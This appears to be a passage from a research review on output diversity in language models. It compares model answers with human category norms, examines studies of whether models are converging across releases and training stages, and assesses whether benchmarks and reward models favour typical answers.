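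People might say "oak" too. To find out, Parikh used category norms, which are counts of the examples people give when psychologists name a category. Battig and Montague published these norms in 1969, and Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky updated them in 2004. Between 633 and 710 people answered for each category in the update, according to Banks and Connell's *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (2022).

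The models' answers were more concentrated than people's first answers in 18 of the 20 categories that the norms share with the census. On average, the modal answer took 69% among models and 36% among people. Some individual answers differ even more:

| Answer | Share among models | Share among people |
|---|---|---|
| oak (tree) | 95% | 31% |
| orange (fruit) | 0.4% | 14% |
| tomato (vegetable) | 0.2% | 11% |
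| doctor (occupation) | 32% | 33% |
| United States (country) | 0.2% | 66% |

The last two rows are the exceptions. The difference for occupations is negligible, and the difference for countries arises because American participants named their own country, while models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. Models may leave out tomatoes because they are botanically fruit, but no similar reason explains why they leave out oranges.

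Comparing eight pooled answers per model with one answer per person is not quite fair, because the pool mixes a model's own variation with the differences between models. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human distributions. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. At least one person had also given the model's answer in 92% of cases, so models differ from people mostly by leaving out human answers, and they seldom add new ones.

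Small changes in wording can change these figures a lot. When asked for "a gemstone", the models divided their answers among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, with diamond at 30%. With the norms' phrase, "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond. For six categories whose wording differed from the norms, Parikh repeated the test with the norms' exact phrase, but only on the 44 models of the earlier panel.

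The procedures also differ. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), in *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada*, report that the American participants had 30 seconds to list as many examples as they could. The census compares the first item on each list with a model's only answer. Someone starting a list may begin with the obvious, while someone asked for a single tree may stop to choose. If so, the norms would make people look more uniform than they would if asked for one answer. Kantner and Lindsay cite earlier evidence that such procedural differences have little effect on norms.

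The participants were American undergraduates in about 2004, and people elsewhere give somewhat different answers:

- In Canada, the shares of participants who gave the top answers first had a correlation of 0.74 with the American shares, or 0.88 without the country category.
- In Britain, Banks and Connell found a correlation of 0.63 for first answers that appeared in both countries' norms. Trees were among the categories that differed most overall.
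- In Australia, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, surveyed 1,011 adults aged 18 to 85. Precious stones closely matched both older Australian norms and recent British ones, but clothing had changed since the 1980s and birds differed from Britain's.

Answers also vary with age. *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* (2021) compared young, middle-aged and older Americans and found moderate agreement in many categories, but not all. The 31% for oak is therefore specific to one group of students. A broader population would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap with the models.

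The census is entirely in English. Davey and colleagues found that models repeat themselves in other languages too, but they measured longer answers with embeddings. Parikh proposes translating all 96 requests and having native speakers check the translations, to find out whether the models' preference for "oak" and "serendipity" comes only from their English training text.

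## Whether models are growing more alike across releases and training stages

The 95% figure for oak describes models available in 2026, so it can't show whether agreement is rising. Two other studies from that year seem to disagree about whether it is. In August, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that different providers' models give increasingly similar answers. In November, Qiu and colleagues concluded that models have become more like themselves but not more like each other. Both groups found that embedding similarity between models had risen, so they differ mainly on whether that measure is enough to show that models are growing more alike.

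### One answer per question from 68 models

Patel and colleagues tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 test questions from Infinity-Chat once, at temperature 1. The models also took the Alternate Uses Task, which Wenger and Kenett had used to ask for creative uses of everyday objects. Each model wrote one list of uses for each of ten objects. Patel and colleagues compared the answers by embedding distance (1 minus the cosine), so a lower distance means the answers are more alike.

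The researchers took the 27 months that had releases and grouped them, in order, into nine bins of three months each. The early bins cover more calendar time because releases were rarer then. Within each bin, the researchers paired models from different providers and averaged each pair's distance over the questions. They fitted a straight line to these averages across the nine bins, so the slope is the average change from one bin to the next.

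Some providers released far more models than others and would have dominated a simple fit. The researchers therefore fitted the line 1,000 times, each time drawing one model at random from every family in every bin. All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of questions:

| Questions | Distance in earliest bin | Distance in latest bin | Median slope per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | under 0.40 | −0.01385 |
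| Infinity-Chat | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

Over the eight steps between bins, the slopes add up to a fall in distance of 0.111 on the Alternate Uses Task and 0.013 on Infinity-Chat, which represents the kinds of requests users actually make. The Infinity-Chat fall is only about 4% of the starting distance and is most visible among releases from 2025 onwards.

The 1,000 negative slopes show that the trend does not depend on which model represents its family. They are weaker evidence about other sources of error, because every run reuses the same questions and each model's single answer to each one. The earliest bins also contain the fewest models, so resampling changes them little, yet Patel and colleagues' diagnostics show that those bins influence the fitted line most. Because providers entered the market at different times, the late bins also compare a different set of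 companies from the early ones.

Format may explain part of the larger fall on the Alternate Uses Task. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text, so the score depends on the list's length, layout and explanations as well as the uses themselves. Wenger, who also co-wrote the new study, had found with Kenett that cutting the answers to single words halved the gap between people and models on this test. If newer models all pad their lists in the same way, the distance will fall even when the uses are as varied as before. Patel and colleagues leave checks on length and structure to future work.

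### How repetition within a model lowers the distance between models

Collecting one answer per question causes a further problem. Embedding distance between two models depends partly on how much each model repeats itself, and a single answer gives no information about that. If the embedding vectors have length 1 and the answers are independent, the expected similarity between models A and B is:

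mean cosine (A, B) = |a| × |b| × cos θ

Here a and b are the average vectors of the two models' answers to a question, |a| and |b| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The square of |a| is the mean cosine between A's own answers, so a model that repeats itself more has a longer average vector.

Suppose cos θ is 0.9 and each model's own answers have a mean similarity of 0.8. The expected similarity between the models is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, a distance of 0.28. If each model repeats itself more, so that its own similarity rises to 0.9, the distance between the models falls to 0.19, although their typical answers still point in the same two directions. A user who switches models gets a more similar answer in the second case, but the cause is repetition within each model, which might need a different remedy than if the models' typical answers had moved closer together.

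Patel and colleagues acknowledge that one answer is only a point estimate of what a model might give. Their data can't show how much of the fall comes from repetition.

### Twenty-five measures

Qiu and colleagues collected answers from 15 open-weight models to measure both kinds of similarity. The models came from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They used a model to discard answers that were off topic, unfinished or mixed with leaked reasoning. Of the 300 questions, 279 still had at least 30 valid answers from every model.

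The 25 measures cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Some are very simple, such as whether an answer contains a list or ends with an offer of further help. The most important new one is InfoMatch, which compares answers sentence by sentence:

1. For each sentence in answer A, find the most similar sentence in answer B by embedding cosine, then average these values.
2. Do the same from B to A.
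3. Take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

If every sentence in a short answer has a close match in a long one (0.9), but much of the long answer has no counterpart in the short one (0.6), InfoMatch gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. Embeddings of the whole answers would mostly reflect their shared topic.

### What readers notice and embeddings miss

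To find out which measures match human judgment, the researchers had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat from 1 to 5, with three annotators for each pair. The annotators first rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they say it). The researchers had edited some answers to vary headings, bullet points and pleasantries without changing the content.

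Meaning mattered most to the readers, but form also counted. With form held constant, meaning ratings had a correlation of 0.714 with overall ratings, and with meaning held constant, form ratings had a correlation of 0.326. The automatic measures differed in how well they tracked each:

- Whole-answer embeddings had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, and the latter is not clearly different from zero.
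- InfoMatch reached 0.606 for meaning, although it uses the same embedding network.
- BLEU, which only counts shared runs of words, reached 0.538 for meaning.
- The best match for form (0.590) was simply whether the two answers agreed in using or not using a list.

In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is. One is a long, formatted text that covers properties and applications, while the other is short and gives a definition that contradicts its own example. Their embedding similarity is 0.852, but readers rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

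InfoMatch's lead over whole-answer embeddings is less certain than it appears from the two numbers, because the sample is small and the annotators often disagreed about meaning. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. The weak link between embeddings and form is better supported, since the annotators agreed much more about form.

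### A score for comparing different measures

The 25 measures have different units, so Qiu and colleagues put them on one scale with a normalised score, N:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to the same question. D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same question, and D_random is the average distance between random pairs from the whole pool, which are mostly answers to different questions. N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer.

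For 18 models (the 15 plus small models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI), three of the scores work out as follows:

- whole-answer embeddings: (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905
- BLEU: (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155, or about 0.34
- formulaic closings: (0.327 − 0.304) / (0.327 − 0.100) = 0.023 / 0.227, or about 0.10

Of the 25 measures, embeddings gave the highest N and closings the lowest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models give similar answers in different words.

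The N of 0.905 depends heavily on the random pairs, which resemble the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. In the same data, the distance between answers from different models is 74% larger than the distance between answers from the same model. If D_random were 0.3, a plausible distance for two answers with different ideas about the same question, N would be (0.3 − 0.176) / (0.3 − 0.101), or about 0.62.

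N has the opposite bias for habits that don't depend on the question, such as always ending with "Let me know if you have any questions." For these habits, random pairs look much like pairs from different models, so N is near 0 even when the differences between models are small. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such measures. They treat N as a rough ranking and use the raw distances to study change over time.

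### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Within models, 22 of the 25 measures changed significantly between the 2024 and 2026 releases, and 17 of those moved towards more repetition. Between models, 21 changed significantly, and 14 of those moved apart. These are some of the changes in distance between models:

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | +9.6% |
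| BLEU | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Lexical diversity (range of vocabulary) | +78.0% |
| Formulaic openings | +85.1% |
| Formulaic closings | +169.0% |

The first two rows can both be right because whole-answer embeddings mostly capture the general theme, while sentence matching captures particular points. For example, two models' advice on managing a classroom could increasingly share the theme of clear rules but still recommend different ones.

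The count of 14 out of 21 is weak evidence of a general trend. Several of the measures overlap, and even 21 independent coin tosses would give 14 or more heads about 9% of the time. The largest increases also concern habits such as signing off with an offer of help, where differences between models don't give the user more ideas to choose from.

The 9.6% rise in sentence-level distance is more relevant because InfoMatch agreed best with readers about meaning. But answer lengths also diverged by 31.5%, and a long answer contains sentences with no match in a short one. Some of the rise may therefore come from length, and Qiu and colleagues do not separate the effect of length from that of meaning.

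### Where the two studies differ

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68, open and closed, from 12 providers | 15 open-weight models from five families |
| Answers per question | 1 | at least 30 valid ones |
| Embedding network | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| What the error estimate redraws | the models within each family | the questions |
| Embedding distance between models | falls about 4% on Infinity-Chat | falls 10.0% |
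| Sentence-level distance between models | not measured | rises 9.6% |

The two groups agree about the direction on the one measure they both used. The apparent conflict comes from the other measures, which Patel and colleagues did not calculate. Scoring their existing Infinity-Chat answers with InfoMatch would show whether the sentence-level rise also appears in large commercial models.

Qiu and colleagues use only five models from each year, which form ten pairs, so one unusual release can change an average considerably. Their significance tests resample the questions but not the models, so they don't show whether another five models would behave the same way. The models also differ in size and architecture from year to year. Qiu and colleagues call the trends descriptive and do not attribute them to any one cause.

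### Release order in the One-Word Census

Parikh measured surprisal in one-word answers, which avoid disputes about length and form, from 58 models in six product lines. Lower surprisal means a model's answers are closer to those of the other models. After adjustment for differences between product lines, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, so later releases tended to give slightly more conventional answers.

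This figure mixes large and small models, however. The Gemini line, for example, runs from 2.5 Pro to the smaller 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero. The lines also differ from one another:

| Line | Correlation between release order and surprisal, within a tier |
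|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | −0.89 |
| Qwen flagships | −0.70 |
| Grok | −0.60 |
| GPT | −0.47 |
| Claude flagships | +0.40 |

DeepSeek, the sixth line, moves up and down without a steady direction.

Claude models first became more conventional, and then some later models became less so. Scores fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model. In the fifth generation, they rose to 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet 5 (1.19), Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed near the bottom. Without Claude, the within-tier correlation is −0.40. Parikh calls this result exploratory because the decision to exclude Claude came after seeing the data.

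Some model lines became more conventional, and the composition of the comparison pool is unlikely to be the reason. Recent models make up most of the pool that defines what is conventional, which could by itself make them look conventional. But when Parikh rescored every model against pools with equal numbers from three release periods, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.986).

DeepSeek's scores suggest that training after the base model can move a model a long way towards or away from the common answers. V3-0324 scores 1.61 bits and V3.2 scores 3.23, although both descend from the same base model. V3.2 went through continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning. Much of the gap comes from wider sampling, since requesting temperature 0 narrows it to 1.48 against 2.03.

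### What fine-tuning can add

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, researchers at the University of British Columbia planted metaphors in fine-tuning data to see which ones a model would adopt. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general questions and answers plus 30 metaphors. These metaphors taught the format but avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images the researchers were studying.

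The fine-tuned model nevertheless had favourites, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the 100 metaphors that it wrote about each topic. The researchers then ran separate training runs with one extra metaphor per topic:

| Image in the extra example | Share of the model's later metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
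| Its sixth most common image | 1–12% |
| A food, such as time as a sandwich | 0% |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. For metaphors, the claim that it can amplify convergence is well supported. After 14 passes through the training data, the model still ignored the sandwich.

Their follow-up experiment weakens the second half. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. An unfamiliar answer therefore needs more examples than a familiar one, but the number is still practical, since seven copies are only about 0.7% of this small training set. The researchers tested only one base model and did not change the overall mix of fine-tuning data, which is where a company would have the most influence.

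They also looked for favourites in base models. Because a base model only continues text, they had it complete the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded the phrase, Llama 3.1 8B completed it with a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B completed it with a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

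Strong favourites therefore exist before instruction tuning, but they depend on the prompt. In another test, placing three familiar metaphors before the phrase produced "a river" 82% of the time, while three less conventional ones cut that to 27%. The favourites can also change during training. The base version of OLMo 3 7B favoured "a thief", but the fine-tuned versions whose answers the paper prints all answered "a river".

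Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit. They started the models' replies in 100 different ways, from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers for each. The numbers the base models chose most often depended on the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, every opening gave nearly the same distribution, which closely matched one that the base model had already produced. Later training mostly concentrated the answers further on the same numbers.

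A distribution from OLMo 2's base model also matched the one Tülu 3 had after fine-tuning, although Tülu 3 comes from a different base model. That could help explain why separately trained models agree. But Samanta and colleagues found each match by searching 100 distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned result, so some resemblance was guaranteed. A stronger test would pick the distribution before fine-tuning, which they propose as future work.

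### Tracking models through training

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, called a checkpoint. Parikh put the 96 census requests to checkpoints from several open models, 20 times each. These are the shares of answers that matched the modal answer of the 105 models:

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation (DPO) | Reinforcement learning |
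|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Supervised fine-tuning produces the largest change in each row, but part of that change is the model learning to answer a request, so Parikh also measured the probabilities the models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the modal answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. For most categories, the preference came from pretraining, and fine-tuning made the model give that answer more often.

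"Serendipity" seems to have a different origin. When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 answers, though a sample of that size could easily miss a word with a probability of 1%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 27 of 198 (14%), and later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The fine-tuning data include examples of a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This may explain the increase, but the evidence is only a correlation.

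The training data may also affect which stage reduces variety most. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 7B along three training routes, using 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to stories. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance among one model's own answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's distance:

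| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct routes use the same three methods but different data. Think learns from the answers of two teacher models, while Instruct draws on more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think's narrower data explain its larger early loss. The comparison is not clean, though, because Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model. Its −38% is therefore a partial recovery from −62%, and might have differed if fine-tuning had started from the base model.

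Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but under 10% remained on a set of programming problems. The reinforcement-learning-only models kept most of their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

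Measuring only wording would have suggested that stories became more diverse between the base model and the finished Think model. A score for the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories were closer in meaning.

### The same checkpoints under different measures

Qiu and colleagues compared two models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, at matching training stages. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The distance fell by about a third at preference optimisation, where the census found little change. The two models also grew closer on sentence matching and word overlap, but further apart in their use of headings and formulaic openings and closings.

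Three measurements of Tülu 3 8B, each from a different study, show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure for Tülu 3 8B | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine among its own answers | 0.706 | 0.802 |
| Embedding distance from OLMo 3 7B | 0.252 | 0.172 |
| Share of one-word answers matching the mode | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The model's longer answers became more alike, while its one-word answers moved slightly away from the common choice. This is probably because people and model judges compare whole replies when they create preference data. Training on those comparisons can change which points a reply covers and how it presents them without changing a one-word answer, such as the tree the model names.

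The mean cosines come from *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, which argues that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages add little. That fits OLMo 3 7B, whose mean cosine rises from 0.790 to 0.822. Tülu 3 8B fits less well. Its mean cosine after fine-tuning, 0.706, falls within Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline of 0.70 to 0.72, so it is weak evidence of convergence. Most of the excess over that baseline appears at preference optimisation.

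Qiu and colleagues had to show the base models example answers to get usable replies, so they do not treat those models as a comparable stage. Their result therefore can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already brought the two models closer by a larger amount. Part of the fall from 0.252 to 0.172 may also come from repetition within each model, which increased at the same stage. The result covers only one pair of models. The Allen Institute for AI developed both, so their preference training may be more alike than that of two competing companies.

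## Whether standard benchmarks, judges and reward models favour the consensus answer

Some researchers blame the similarity of models' answers on how developers score the models. This criticism combines three claims: that benchmarks ignore variety, that scorers penalise distinctive answers, and that the scoring has made models converge. A benchmark can ignore variety without penalising rare answers, and a reward model can give rare answers lower scores without being the main reason that models agree. There is good evidence for the first claim, but less for the other two.

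### Benchmarks that score one answer

The main evidence for the first claim is the NoveltyBench survey by Zhang and colleagues. It covered 67 benchmark papers from the conferences COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025, and over 90% of them scored only one answer per question.

This design is right for questions with one correct answer. It also suits tasks such as programming, where Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the variety lost in training consisted of wrong answers. The 90% figure combines these tests with tests of open-ended tasks, so it overstates how often the design is a fault.

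It is a fault in tests of creative writing. Schapiro and colleagues describe three of them:

- Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking comes from users' votes between two models' answers to the same request.
- EQ-Bench has Claude Sonnet compare models' pieces on 32 prompts, using nine criteria.
- Mazur Creative Writing has several model judges check whether a short story includes a set of required elements and how well it is told.

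All three benchmarks score each piece on its own or against another model's. A model could give every user who sent the same prompt the same plot, and the score would not show it. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about the models of 2024, the writer Gwern could not think of any benchmark that penalised mode collapse. NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat now measure it separately, but they don't change the older benchmarks' scoring.

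### What 31,250 human ratings show

A scorer penalises distinctiveness when it marks a rare answer below an equally good common one. The closest large dataset for testing this is the set of human ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected for 50 of the Infinity-Chat questions. For each question, they sorted all the models' answers into 15 groups and took one answer from each, so that the raters would see a varied selection. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. Twenty-five people also compared each of ten pairs of answers per question, for a total of 12,500 comparisons.

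The researchers then checked how well three kinds of automatic score agreed with the average human rating:

- For 56 language models, the score was the negative of the answer's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.
- Six reward models gave their usual numerical scores.
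- Four model judges gave ratings from 1 to 5. These were two models, GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions.

The scorers' agreement with human ratings was modest overall and lower for answers that people had rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these scorers are poorly calibrated when several answers are equally good, and that they fail to reward the range of answers people like.

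However, narrowing the range of human scores lowers any correlation, even if the scorer is just as good as before. Height predicts weight well among all adults but poorly among adults who are within a centimetre of each other in height. If r is the correlation in the full set and u is the spread of human scores in the subset as a fraction of the full spread, the expected correlation in the subset is:

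r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If human scores follow a bell curve, the 40% that lie closest together have a spread of 0.297 times the full one. For the reward models, r is 0.330, so the expected correlation is 0.098 / 0.949 = 0.103. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.096. The expected figures in this table come from the same calculation:

| Scorer | All answers | Closest 40%, chosen across all questions | Expected from the narrower range | Closest 40% within each question |
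|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (perplexity) | 0.361 | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.341 |
| Reward models | 0.330 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.300 |
| Model judges | 0.305 | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.226 |

The narrower range is therefore enough to explain the large drop. The last column supports this. Choosing similar answers within each question keeps the differences between questions, so the overall range stays wider and agreement falls much less. Only the model judges still show a noticeable drop. Jiang and colleagues describe their finding as consistent across ways of choosing the subset, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which way is used.

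The results for disputed answers are less stable. The reward models' correlation was 0.292 among the 120 answers (of 750) with the most mixed ratings and −0.073 among the 30 most mixed, where the margin of error is about ±0.36. When the researchers instead ranked answers by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' agreement stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, no worse than in the full set. Disputed answers also have a narrow range of average ratings, because an average near 1 or 5 requires raters to agree.

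Weak agreement with people does not show that a scorer prefers the most common answer. A reward model that favoured rare answers or scored at random would also agree weakly with people. The same ratings could be used to test for this preference directly. Each rated answer represents a group of similar ones, and some groups are presumably much larger than others. If scorers favour the consensus, they should score answers from large groups higher than answers from small groups, even when people rated the answers equally.

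Jiang and colleagues' broader worry applies even if reward models don't favour the consensus answer. If people like two answers equally but a reward model always scores one higher, training on it will make the other rarer, whichever was more common to begin with. Any consistent bias can narrow a model's output like this, and if several companies' reward models share the bias, their models will shift towards the same answer.

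### Typicality bias in preference data

The perplexity correlation of 0.361 means that people gave higher ratings to answers that were more predictable to language models. This may reflect a preference for typical answers, but a correlation like this would arise even without one, because garbled and irrelevant answers are both unpredictable and bad. A fairer test of the preference has to hold quality constant.

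Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attempted this. They propose that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. They base the idea on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Their model of the reward that an answer y to a request x receives is:

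r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise. The base model's probability approximates how typical the answer is of ordinary text. If α is above 0, raters tend to give the more typical of two equally useful answers a higher score.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. To compare answers of different lengths, they used the average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07.

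With the Llama estimate, an answer that is more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the differences in typicality between paired answers has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. Typical answers therefore have an advantage, but they often lose. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

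They also tested four preference datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The lowest figure is within the margin of error (about two points) of chance. These datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so this check doesn't control for quality at all. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. Its figures run from 57.5% to 60.2%, so GPT-4 favoured the more probable answer about as often as the human raters did.

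### How far the controls go

Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in many other ways. One may be clearer, better organised or closer to what the user asked for, and those qualities could make it more probable and more helpful. Ratings on a short scale are also coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a later dataset in the same series, reports that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Two answers with equal correctness scores may likewise differ in correctness.

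Length is another possible explanation, and the test did not control for it. Longer answers often have a higher average probability per token, because the earlier text makes the later text easier to predict. People also tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the preferred answers in training data tend to be longer, and that adjusting for length substantially reorders models in a ranking based on human votes. Some of the estimated typicality bias could therefore be a preference for longer answers.

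It is also hard to tell when a preference is a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, notes that the effect of an answer's style is hard to separate from what users really prefer. If familiar phrasing makes an explanation easier to follow, a rater who favours it is partly rewarding quality.

The main limitation of this evidence on consensus ideas is that it doesn't separate wording from content. The probability of a long answer depends mostly on its phrasing, so a strange idea in conventional prose can count as typical, and a common river metaphor in odd prose can count as atypical. The HelpSteer estimate shows that raters lean towards predictable text, but not that they would mark down a good metaphor because few other writers use it.

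Research on images offers a better design. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) pairs an image that matches a prompt with an adversarial alternative. Six annotators chose the better match and were told not to favour an image for being common, realistic or prototypical unless the prompt required it. The paper then tests automatic metrics against the majority choice. A version for text could pair a valid but rare answer with a typical one that misses part of the request, and count how often a reward model picks the wrong one.

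### From a small bias to mode collapse

Even a small bias could matter, because training can amplify it. Preference training typically maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues put their reward formula into the known solution to this problem and obtain:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

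When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and γ is 2, the new probabilities are 66%, 24% and 11%. Typicality breaks ties, so it has the most influence on questions with many good answers.

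The measured α can't go straight into this formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, γ is 1 + α / (βL). Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.57. For a one-token answer, γ would be 6.7, and the most likely joke in the example would rise from 50% to about 97%. For a 100-token answer, γ would be only 1.06, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.95. The measured bias therefore implies little sharpening for long answers. It would imply a lot for one-word answers, but only if the HelpSteer estimate holds for them, which is untested.

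The proposed remedy, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. When asked for a joke about coffee five times, the model told the same joke every time, about coffee that got mugged. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it told five different ones. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When asked for American states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset, whereas ordinary requests mostly produced California and Texas.

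These results show that tuned models can still produce the less common answers. They are weak evidence that typicality bias suppressed those answers, because asking for five jokes would give more variety whatever had reduced the variety of single replies. Asking for probabilities may also add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.8% and Verbalized Sampling 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

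### More capable models and less varied ones

If scoring drives convergence, models that do well on standard tests might vary their answers less, and Schapiro and colleagues found this pattern. Diversity on Infinity-Chat questions had a correlation of −0.59 with scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, and utility on NoveltyBench had the correlation of −0.32 mentioned earlier.

These two correlations appear to be based on only about 21 and 24 models, so the first could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to −0.21, and the second from −0.64 to 0.10. The models are also not independent, since many come from the same few companies.

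Errors can raise a weak model's diversity on Infinity-Chat, whereas poor answers add less to NoveltyBench's utility score. Part of the −0.59 may therefore reflect differences in competence, but the two figures also come from different questions and sets of models.

Even a precise correlation would not show that the tests caused the loss of variety. Stronger models tend to be larger and newer and to have had more post-training, and any of these could both raise exam scores and reduce variety. MMLU-Pro contains no requests for poems or recommendations, so it can't reward consensus answers to them. It could influence those answers only through the choices developers make to score well on it.

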